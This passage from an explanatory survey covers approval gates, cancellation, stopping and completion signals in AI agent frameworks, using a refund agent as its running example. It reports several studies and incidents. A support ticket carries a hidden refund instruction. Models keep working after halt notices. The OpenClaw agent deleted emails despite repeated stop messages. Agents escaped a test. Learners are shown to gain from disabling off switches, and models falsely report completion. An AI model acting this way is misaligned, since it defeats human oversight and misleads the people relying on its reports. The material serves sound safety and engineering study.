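Whether cancelling a run also stops a tool depends on how the tool is written, which managers would not see. If a Python tool runs on a separate thread (work that runs alongside the main program), the thread continues after the run is cancelled, so a refund can go out after the caller has been told that the run is over. The same tool stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tried it when it was written so that the main program could interrupt it. In LangGraph.js, a tool written that way still keeps running, because JavaScript has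 no way to interrupt such work once it has begun.

The frameworks handle timeouts differently. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from outside, and the action took effect after it had passed. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only once the action was done. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it can't cancel, which is inconvenient for the developer but prevents a false report that the tool has stopped.

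A common suggestion is to use a durable-execution engine, software that records each completed step so that a long process can survive a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, one of the best-known engines. The repeats disappeared, but parallel actions still took effect during an approval wait, and some tasks still finished after a cancellation or a timeout. This behavior is consistent with Temporal's documentation, so Khan counts it as a contrast rather than a failure to deliver what was promised.

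### How often models set off the leak

A framework can leak only if something makes it run a consequential action in parallel with a pause. Khan tested how often models would do this by giving them ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools. Of the runs in which each model made the consequential call, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, requested it together with a lookup in 14%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

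Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran three of the tasks that tended to produce such combined requests. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect while the run was waiting for approval. This happened every time a model made a combined request. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of the 215 runs, Llama 3.3 for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. The fourth model, from DeepSeek, accounted for none because it never made a combined request.

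That perfect record is partly due to the set-up. Khan's workflow had the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the 215 leaks show what happens when a developer puts a gate beside an action instead of in front of it. A gate on the payment tool, as in LangChain's guide, holds the payment until someone answers and lets only the lookup through. The result is a good reason to check where the gates are, but weaker evidence that a correctly placed gate fails.

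Ordinary work triggered the leak much less. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a public benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service. None of the 71 turns that included a consequential call also included a lookup. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time, so Khan calls the gap "latent." GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential call, while Claude never did.

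This caution is only a habit, and it fails on some tasks. Khan wrote five tasks that each required two actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and emailing them is the same kind of task. An attacker can also cause a model to request actions together. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund inside a customer's support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may do this more or less often.

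A search of public bug trackers found only 13 direct user reports of related failures, including repeated actions and runs that continued after cancellation. None described a parallel action taking effect while someone was deciding. As Khan points out, people affected by that leak might not notice it, so its frequency in real deployments is unknown.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework that runs actions in parallel must either make every action in the step wait for the decision, which slows the work, or let some proceed without waiting. To avoid both, it needs a checkpoint that each action must pass just before it takes effect, whatever order the actions run in. Khan built such a checkpoint, SoundGate, as a separate program.

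Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the run's identity, a fixed label for the action (such as "refund, order 4471") and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate refuses the action if someone has cancelled the run, if the same action has already gone through, or if a person has rejected it. It holds actions that need approval and releases the rest. If LangGraph reruns the refund code after a pause, the second refund has the same label as the first, so SoundGate refuses it. SoundGate also refuses actions from a thread that keeps running after its run is cancelled, since the thread must still submit each action before taking it.

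When Khan routed the 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, none leaked. In 20 τ-bench retail episodes where the test approved everything, SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent requested and typically added about a millisecond to each. Khan also applied mathematical proof and automated checking to SoundGate's decision rules, which exposed two bugs that ordinary tests had missed. One of them could have released the same action twice.

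The guarantee holds only if every side effect goes through the gate, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. If a programmer forgets to connect a tool, that tool can act without approval and nobody gets a warning. Khan's stricter version uses the operating system to block tools from every network address except the gate's, so an unconnected tool fails with an error the first time it tries to act. Tools that act through shared files need further restrictions. The gate can also break, and while it is down, no side effects happen.

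SoundGate would not fix the retailer's email by itself either, because it releases any action that doesn't need approval, even while another waits. The retailer would have to mark the email as needing approval too. It would be simpler to have the software send the email only after the payment provider confirms the refund.

### Approved work that never happens

All four of Khan's clauses forbid something, so a gate that blocked everything would satisfy them. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) add the opposite requirement, that approved work must get done if it is still possible and its conditions still hold. They ran matched cases that differed only in the decision, and judged the outcome by the state of the business records, not by the agent's account.

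In the first test, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each handled 100 retail cases twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved cases and carried out none of the 300 rejected actions. In one of the seven unfinished cases, a customer had approved two changes, and the model made one and asked again about the other. In another, the model stopped to disclose a price difference, which a customer might want. Because each model faced only 100 rejections, its true rate of ignoring them could still be as high as 3.7%.

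Frameworks lost far more approved work than the models did. Deng and colleagues gave Google's Agent Development Kit three tasks, each with two cancellations that needed approval. When both approvals arrived in one reply, the framework carried out only one cancellation, in all three tasks and with all three models. It carried out both when the approvals arrived separately.

CrewAI did worse in a test of a feature that attaches human feedback to a workflow step, in a later release than the one Khan examined. The framework recorded every approval, but after certain pauses it never put the approved step back in its queue. It lost 336 of 672 approved actions, while all 672 rejections held. After a patch restored the missing bookkeeping, it lost no approved actions. The 50% loss rate reflects how many test cases hit the faulty path, since the researchers replayed 42 proposals many times. A company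 using CrewAI would not necessarily lose half its approvals, but it could lose every approval that follows that path.

This kind of failure is harder to spot than a wrong payment. The manager has clicked "Approve" and the log records the approval, but the customer never gets the refund.

Deng and colleagues also looked at what people build on top of such software. They selected 100 public workflows that had approval steps and were built in n8n, a platform where users connect apps and AI models in a flowchart. They could compare the outcomes of approval and rejection in 59 of them. A rejection stopped the action in 55 but not in the other four. Three of those replied to a customer, queued a video for production or published a social media post without checking which button the person had pressed. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status to "Approved." Changing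 that word fixed the workflow. Because the researchers picked workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, 4 in 59 is not an estimate for n8n as a whole. All four would pass an audit that checked only for an approval step, but testing the "Reject" button once would expose the fault in any of them.

### Approvals that go stale

An approval can also be recorded and carried out correctly but still be wrong by the time it takes effect. Deng and colleagues showed this with banking tools on the Agno framework. In one test, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another authorised payment then used up the reserve before the run resumed. The transfer still went out in all four runs with each of three models. In a related test, the person sent a follow-up message withdrawing approval for the transfer and approved a different one. Agno made the old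 transfer before it processed the message, again in all four runs with each model.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls this a stale approval. Suppose the retailer limits refunds to $1,000 a day and has paid out $900. An $80 refund goes to the manager, who has no reason to object. While the manager is at lunch, a second agent pays a $70 refund, which is also within the limit. If the harness then acts on the manager's approval, the total comes to $1,050, even though each decision was right when it was made.

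One remedy is to check the limit again just before the payment. This prevents the overspending, but the harness then has to block a refund that the manager approved. Another is to reserve the $80 when the request goes to the manager. The second agent then finds only $20 available, and its refund has to wait or fail.

Peng and Wu compared these approaches in simulations with scripted transfers. When another transfer competed for the same budget during the wait, rechecking invalidated every pending approval, while reserving the money preserved them all. Reservations slowed other work somewhat. In the most crowded test, 12% of the unrelated transfers finished during a one-second approval wait with reservations, compared with 18% with rechecking. That seems a small drawback compared with asking a manager to decide everything twice, although if nobody answers a request, the money stays tied up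 until the reservation expires.

They also simulated 256 attempted purchases by agents that shared budgets and stock. When Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checked the rules before each purchase, about 72 purchases went through on average, and about 13 of those relied on outdated information. Peng and Wu's own system, MasuGate, let through about 71, all valid. The test used one particular way of connecting Microsoft's toolkit to a database, so it shows the danger of separating the check from the payment more than a defect in the toolkit.

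Even a check made just before an action can be out of date when the action runs. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes two sessions that work on the same file. One reads the file and queues a change for approval. The other gets approval first and saves a newer version. When the queued change is approved, it can overwrite the newer work, although nobody has revoked anything. Comparing version numbers before writing helps, but another change can still be saved between the comparison and the write. Preventing this requires a single indivisible operation that both checks and writes. For the refund agent, the database should confirm that an order is still unrefunded and mark it as refunded in one operation, so that two agents can't both find it unrefunded and both pay.

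### Tying an approval to what the person reviewed

In many systems, the only trace of an approval is a log entry such as "Alice approved." The entry doesn't show which version of the refund list Alice saw, what evidence came with it or which refund policy applied at the time. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording all three and having a program check the record before anything irreversible happens.

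Suppose the manager has to approve a file of 380 refunds. The software first notes which version of the refund policy is in force and which earlier decisions are on record. It then saves a copy of the evidence shown to the manager. When the manager approves the file, the software adds a record to a ledger that no one can alter. The record includes a hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if even one refund changes.

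Only one program, the commit adapter, holds the password for the payment system. Before it pays, it checks four things:

- The run passed through the right kind of approval for the route it took. If refunds to business customers need the finance manager, a clerk's approval doesn't count.
- The decision relied on the policy version and the ledger noted at the start.
- The file about to be paid has the same hash as the approved one. If the agent has added a 381st refund, the hashes differ and the adapter refuses.
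- If the software reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, it was entitled to do so.

The same applies to edits. If the manager removes three refunds, the record contains hashes of the original file, the edit and the edited file, and the adapter will pay only the refunds in the edited file.

Reusing a decision saves the manager time, but the design allows it only if the policy version is the same, the new case exactly matches the old one on a set of listed features, and the original reviewer's credentials are sufficient for the new case. The software must also write a new record each time. To measure how much work reuse would save, Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions. The public data lacked reviewers' credentials, so they could test only the matching. Exact matches would have spared people 0.9% of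 the code reviews and 72% of the decisions about writing suggestions. But about 38% of the reused decisions about writing suggestions differed from what the person had actually decided, so cases that match on every listed feature can still need different decisions.

The researchers also tried a rule that let short, low-risk translations skip review. Human editors had decided differently on roughly 63% of the translations it exempted. The ledger made it easy to trace the problem to the rule, which an ordinary log might not have done. The researchers did not compare the design with an approval system in actual use, so its practical advantage is untested.

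It also depends on the adapter being the only way to pay. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands in an environment where they can access the user's credentials. An agent with that access could bypass the adapter. To prevent this, the retailer would have to keep the payment password out of the agent's environment.

The four checks can still let a stale approval through. They confirm that the payment matches what the manager approved under the policy noted at the start, but not whether another agent has since used up the refund budget. The retailer still needs to either reserve the money beforehand or recheck the budget at the moment of payment. LangChain similarly advises developers to reread the price, stock level and policy after a long pause, before making the change.

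## Stopping a run in progress

The finance manager may already have approved all 380 refunds when the customer-service worker notices the split shipments. The run then has to stop, even though the agent is paying what the manager approved.

### How much happens before a stop

If the agent issues 40 refunds a minute, and the worker takes three minutes to notice the fault and 30 seconds to stop the run, 140 refunds go out. As in the earlier example, about a quarter of these are wrong, or some 37 refunds. At $50 each, the loss is more than $1,800.

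The run issues 120 of the 140 refunds before the worker notices the fault, so a stop button that worked instantly would prevent only 20. Slowing the run to 10 refunds a minute would help more, because the same worker would stop it after 35. The full batch would take 38 minutes instead of nine and a half, which hardly matters to someone waiting for a refund.

Three minutes may be optimistic. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law deals with stopping machines, describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone could use, and he died ten days later. A working button that anyone may press helps only if someone recognises the danger and acts, and the refund run would be over in less than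 half the time those riders had.

Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, what was missing was mostly the technical means for agentic systems, and mostly legal authority for informational and economic harms. People probably stop AI systems more often than these data suggest, since a stop that comes early enough leaves no incident to report.

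### Four ways to stop a run

The worker could tell the model to stop, use a command that makes the harness end the loop, have an engineer force the program to quit, or have someone revoke the agent's payment credentials.

| Way to stop | Who can use it | What it depends on | What it can leave half done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | Anyone who can write to the agent | The model notices the message and obeys it | The current tool call and any steps the model chooses to finish |
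| Harness command | Anyone with the stop button or command | The harness accepts the command, and the tools can be interrupted | Tool calls in progress and background programs |
| Killing the process | Someone with access to the computer | That person finds every process, and nothing restarts them | Payments sent but not recorded, and work already passed to other systems |
| Revoking credentials | Whoever administers the payment account | The payment provider checks the credentials for every payment | Payments already accepted, and records the agent can no longer update |

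Stops further down the table depend less on the model, but fewer people can use them. The customer-service worker can probably type a message but is unlikely to have the administrator's password for the payment account. Automatic spending and loop limits work without human action, but they don't respond to a wrong refund.

Work can continue even after several of these stops have been used together. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's access token and sees the agent's process exit. But the agent had already put a message in another system's queue, and a remote worker program can still act on it. For the retailer, that could be a file of 50 refunds waiting at the payment provider. Unlike the late tool calls that Khan found, this work has already left the agent's software.

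Zhu and Wang propose retiring the run's authority in a central record, then having each outside service install a block, or "fence," against anything that still relies on that authority. The system must also account for messages in transit. In their simulations, a late action took effect in two cases with cancellation alone and in one where the central record had changed but there was no fence. It was rejected in the two cases that used both measures. The simulations didn't include a real payment provider or any other real outside service, and the method can't guarantee a stop at a service that offers no way to check or block pending work.

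The proposed system reports one of three results: stopped, not stopped or unknown. It never counts a timeout as a successful stop. The same reporting would be useful on the retailer's dashboard, since "cancellation sent" is easy to misread as "no more refunds will go out."

Revocation can also interrupt work unrelated to the fault if it shuts down a worker program that handles exchanges for another department too. Zhu and Wang therefore let the program continue, provided it switches to an authorisation that doesn't depend on the stopped run.

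A run is also harder to stop when agents start other agents, or sub-agents, because each may have its own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal and technical controls on agents, would have the revocation of a credential also invalidate every credential derived from it, directly or indirectly. It also describes NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments and issues new credentials on restart, so the old ones no longer work.

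People outside the retailer may also be able to stop the run. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An agent that relied on either model could have lost it halfway through a job. The following month, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI took another four days to trace them. A company under attack can shut agents out of its own systems but may be unable to end their runs.

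### The OpenClaw inbox

A widely reported incident in February 2026 involved three of these ways to stop a run. Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can control through chat apps. In posts quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), Yue says she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation, and her instruction was lost. Anthropic warns that this can happen with its own software.

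The agent began deleting emails. A screenshot shows that Yue asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later exchange in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host."

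Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent tried to delete them.

The typed messages probably failed because the harness recognised a stop word only when it was the whole message. A copy of a later code change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows that the harness had previously recognised only "/stop" and six single words: "stop," "esc," "abort," "wait," "exit" and "interrupt." "Stop" alone should have ended the run, but the harness would have handled "Stop don't do anything" as ordinary conversation.

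The developers soon added Yue's phrases. OpenClaw (2026) lists "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the new commands in test release 2026.2.24. The current help page, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, gives 20 English stop phrases, and a stop command still has to be a message of its own. By default, any other message sent during a run goes to the model at its next step, including "Stop deleting my emails", which is not on the list. A clearly labelled button would be safer than a list of phrases, because someone in a hurry wouldn't have to guess the right words.

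The help page tells users who want to stop a background program started by the agent to ask the agent to run a kill command, so they are again relying on the model.

### Noticing a halt and obeying it

Yue's case is weak evidence about whether models obey an order to stop, because it is unclear when her messages reached the model. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this directly. Agents had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After the first or second command, a notice told the agent to stop, run no further commands and report what it had done. The notice appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

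Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of the 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job. Munirathinam then repeated the version with the notice in the command output, using GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Where the notice appeared | Mentioned the halt | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
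| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeat test | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Noticing a halt and obeying it are therefore separate problems. Moving the notice into the conversation got the OpenAI models to mention it every time, but typically only after they had finished the work. Gemini stopped in 80% of its trials, and in three others it mentioned the halt but kept going. Munirathinam measured noticing by what the agent wrote, so a model that registered the notice without mentioning it would count as not noticing.

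Models were more willing to stay away from a server than to stop work they had begun. In a separate test, agents saw a notice barring automated access as they connected. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini in 11. Llama 3.3 registered the notice in only three trials and did not withdraw in any of them. Whether a model turns back at the start is evidently a poor guide to whether it will stop midway. Gemini withdrew least often of the other four models but had the highest score in the halt test, where GPT-4o-mini scored zero.

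Asking the agents to slow down didn't work either. They ran about as many commands with a notice asking for a slower pace as they did without one. The retailer should therefore set the limit of 10 refunds a minute in the harness.

In Munirathinam's last experiment, which used a simulated task, the harness stopped the run instead of leaving that decision to the model. It scanned every tool result for the halt marker and ended the loop as soon as the marker appeared. This worked in all 120 trials with a halt, across six models, and caused no false stops in 60 trials without one. When the models made the decision themselves, they stopped in only 28 of 120 trials and took 195 further actions in total. Gemini accounted for 20 of those stops, and the other five models stopped in eight of their 100 trials.

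The perfect score follows from the design, because a model can't continue a loop that the harness has ended. The score confirms that the code worked with six models, but it doesn't measure the models' behaviour. If the harness obeys a halt marker anywhere in the tool output it scans, a customer with no authority over the refund run could stop all of it by putting the marker in an order note. To prevent this, the retailer would need to accept halts only from a source it had authenticated.

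The halt tests used short, read-only tasks. A model that runs two more harmless checks may be wrapping up, which is less worrying than continuing to send money. The models are also old, with GPT-4o dating from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. The newest in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, was among the five that each stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials when the decision was theirs. There appears to be no comparable public test of the leading models of late 2026, so the retailer would have to run its own. Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests, which is another reason not to rely on their cooperation.

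### Changing the task midway

The worker may not need to end the run if they can tell the agent to leave out split shipments. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) tests how well agents handle such changes, using InterruptBench, a benchmark of 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a map and a discussion forum. The agent begins with an incomplete or mistaken request, and a later correction adds a requirement, fixes an error or removes an unnecessary condition. By default, the correction arrives once the agent has taken 60% as many actions as it took in an uninterrupted run on the original request.

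After a requirement was added, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks, the most of the six models, and Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%, the fewest. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the addition. Opus completed 70 tasks that it had failed without the added requirement and failed only one that it had completed without it.

These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of how well agents handle interruptions, because the comparison runs never received the missing information. There is no way to tell how many tasks the models would have failed even with the full request from the start. The same limitation applies when information arrives in several messages. Opus's score rose from about 5% with none of the messages to 42% with three, but each message supplied something the agent needed. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse after the third message than after the second,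 though the difference is one task in 165.

In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In a failed attempt, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported times for the wrong route. In a successful one, it updated the starting point and recalculated.

A refund agent could make the same mistake if it agreed to exclude split shipments but kept working through its original list. It is safer to pause the payments, have the agent rebuild the list, and check that the new list excludes split shipments. InterruptBench uses models from 2025. It tests only changes of instruction, so it provides no evidence about orders to halt.

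### Stopping in a safe state

Stopping a run partway through a task can leave records that don't match what happened. Suppose the agent's payment tool sends a customer's refund through the payment provider and then marks the order as refunded. If someone kills the process between the two steps, the customer has the money but the order isn't marked as refunded, so the next run may refund it again.

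A halted system is in a safe state if it can be left that way without causing further harm. For the refund run, this could mean that no payment is in progress, every completed payment is on record and no email is queued to tell a customer about a refund that won't arrive. The EU's AI Act, which requires a stop function for high-risk systems, also refers to a halt "in a safe state."

Industrial engineers have long dealt with the problem of stopping a process safely. Perez explains that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, while category 2 also uses a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

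For the refund agent, killing the process is like a category 0 stop. A controlled stop would refuse new refunds, let the current one finish, record it and then end the run. At 40 refunds a minute, this should take a second or two and might let one more wrong refund through. Accurate records are usually worth that risk. If an attacker has taken over the agent, though, the retailer should cut it off at once and repair the records later.

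Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or access to tools. A soft stop could lock the payment tool but still let the agent read the order database and report what it had done. A hard stop would also block the agent from reading the database and reporting.

Something also has to carry out the final steps. Munirathinam's halt standard allows an agent to do only what is needed to reach a safe state, after which it should report and hand back control. That means relying on the model, which the tests give little reason to do. The retailer could instead write the shutdown steps as ordinary code in the harness, so that they run whether or not the model complies.

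### What rollback can restore

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. It works well for things that the retailer controls and has saved, such as files, order notes and the agent's record of its own progress. It can't undo an email already sent or a promise already made to a customer. Zhu and Wang state that their method stops future actions but doesn't undo those that services have already accepted.

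A payment falls in between. The retailer can ask 37 customers to return $50 each, but this is a new transaction that some may refuse. Engineers call such an action compensation, since it offsets the earlier one without erasing it. Compensation can itself cause harm, for example if the retailer demands money back from a customer who was owed it.

Restoring only part of the system can make things worse. If an engineer restores the order database to its state before the run, all 140 refunds will look unpaid, even though the customers have the money. The restore will also erase any orders that other customers placed in the meantime. Before starting another run, the retailer should check its records against the payment provider's and correct the differences.

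Planning can make more actions reversible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a game in which an agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one lets the agent move it back later. The retailer could similarly hold each refund for half an hour before sending it to the payment provider. A worker who stopped the run after three and a half minutes could then cancel all 140 refunds. The stop command would also have to freeze the held refunds, or they would go out after the agent had stopped.

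### What interruptions teach a learning agent

Interrupting an agent that learns from experience can also distort what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn more reward. The robot earns 1 for carrying in boxes from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. In a slightly simplified version, going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wants it to carry boxes and only meant to protect it from the rain.

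An agent might also learn to disable the off switch. Leike and colleagues show this incentive in another small game. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 at each step, for up to 100 steps. The direct route crosses a square where there is a 50% chance that an interruption will hold the agent until the steps run out. That route earns less than −25 on average. If the agent takes a short detour to press a button that turns off the interruptions, it always reaches the goal, so an agent that only maximises reward will press the button.

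Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, interruptions don't change what it learns to do when nobody interrupts it. They treat an interruption as a temporary override in which the agent follows substitute instructions, such as "move away from the edge," as though it had chosen those actions itself. Whether this distorts what the agent learns depends on its learning algorithm.

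Q-learning, a common algorithm, values an action by assuming the agent will take the best action next. Sarsa, another algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an operator forced it. Suppose the robot gets 0.6 for sorting inside and 1 for carrying a box outside, but half the time it steps outside, an operator sends it back in and it gets 0. Q-learning still values stepping outside at 1, more than sorting. Sarsa values it at 0.5, so the robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a variant, Safe Sarsa, that learns from the action the agent would have chosen without the override.

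The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so at first the override must sometimes fail even when someone presses the button. Its reliability can then rise toward 100%. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof for Q-learning, the override works 90% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99% after 10,000. Such failures may be tolerable in a simulation, but not for a robot near a cliff.

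Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any predictable environment a computer could simulate. No one could build this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption. They leave open whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, including those that adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Leike and colleagues report that unmodified policy-gradient methods, one such family, are not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes fixes this.

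Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, but the refund agent's model normally doesn't learn during a run, so stopping it once won't teach it to avoid being stopped. The risk arises if the developer later trains a new version on records of past runs and counts every halted run as a failure. The new version could then learn to avoid actions that prompt people to step in, such as reporting doubtful orders.

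Planned interruptions call for almost the opposite behaviour. If the retailer shuts its systems down for maintenance at two every morning, the agent should finish its current refund and start nothing new. An agent that learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare for the shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution. For the refund agent, the harness could stop accepting new refunds at five to two.

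## Deciding that the work is finished

In the bare loop, an uninterrupted refund run ends the first time the model replies without calling a tool. Builders can choose other signals for ending the run, and their choice determines who or what decides that the refunds are done.

### What ends a normal run

| What ends the run | In the refund run | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call | The agent writes "All 400 refunds are out" | The reply may be a question |
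| A fixed phrase or a "done" tool | The agent calls a tool named "finish" | The model may call it too early or never |
| A rule in the harness | The run ends when the list has no unpaid orders left | The list may be wrong |
| A test | A script compares the payments with the approved list | The script may check the wrong thing |
| A person's acceptance | The finance manager signs off the report | The manager may not look closely |

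Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, surveyed what stops the agent loop in 17 widely used frameworks. In 13, it is normally a signal from the model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's kits stop when the model replies without a tool call, CAMEL stops when a fixed "task done" phrase appears in the text, and smolagents stops when the model calls a final-answer tool. In three others, a rule in the software determines when the loop ends. The survey leaves CrewAI unclassified because its documentation gives a maximum number of passes but no rule for a normal ending.

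A rule in the software can end a run without checking the work. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, one of the three, counts rounds and by default stops after five. The researchers picked the frameworks for variety, so 13 of 17 is not a market share, but it does show that letting the model end its own run is common.

In one customer-service simulation, a model ended the run by calling the "done" tool when the customer's connection measured 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, sets a run's status to "finished" whenever the model replies with text and no tool call. Its code defines "finished" as having completed the task, and it has a separate status for runs that are stuck. It would therefore mark a refund agent as finished even if the agent had only paused to ask about split shipments.

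### How well models report their progress

Wang and colleagues used τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark, to test whether models can be trusted to decide that their work is finished. They told each agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but work remains, or completed.

To find the right tag for a message, they replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated environment, then checked whether anything in the environment had changed and whether the task's conditions for success held. They did this before looking at the model's tag, so its wording couldn't influence the answer. They accepted either "gathering information" or "ready to act" before the first change, because the two can't be told apart from the state of the environment.

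Of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks, four mostly left the tag out. The other seven used it, but their accuracy depended heavily on the stage of the task. The table gives the share of correct tags for four generations of OpenAI models.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
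| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.5 nearly always tagged its stage correctly before it acted and usually did at the end, but its tags were almost always wrong in between. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage that the agent had already left. The retailer's dashboard could therefore show "ready to act" when 150 refunds have gone out. Someone who believed it might start the run again and pay those customers twice.

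GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem. It never mislabeled work still in progress, but it labeled finished work as unfinished more than half the time. It did not use "completed" at any of the 42 checkpoints where the customer had not yet written something like "fixed" or "thanks," or at any of the 18 where it had passed the customer to a human. It may have treated the tag as meaning "the customer's problem is solved," which would be sensible, but the experiment can't confirm that it did. A harness that waited for this tag would rarely stop Astra too early, but it could leave the agent running, with access to its payment tool, after the last refund.

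The Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol figures also depend on a correction. Both models wrapped their replies in JSON, a data format, and the researchers removed the wrapper before scoring. Without that step, Astra scored zero at every stage. A retailer's harness that expected a plain tag would also fail to read these replies, even if the model's assessment of its progress was correct.

An agent's reports also depend on what it can still do. In scripted tasks with one step left, Wang and colleagues removed the tool for that step and added a note that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the step still hadn't been done. Some models may have meant that they had nothing left to do themselves. The retailer could create the same situation by locking the payment tool and handing the remaining refunds to its accounts team.

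Models that had wrongly reported completion repeated the error in all 820 answers when the researchers asked them directly about the stage.

They also compared stopping rules on two-step tasks. When the harness relied on tags and ended a run if one was missing, agents completed 40.8% of the tasks. With a rule based on tool calls, they completed 53.8%, and most failures were runs in which the agent sent a message when it should have acted. When the harness tracked the task itself and told the agent to carry on, agents again completed 40.8%. That rose to 81.1% when the message also allowed the agent to use default values for missing details. The instructions differed between the arrangements, so the test can't isolate the effect of each rule. But having software decide when to stop evidently isn't enough if the agent lacks permission to do the remaining work.

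### False success

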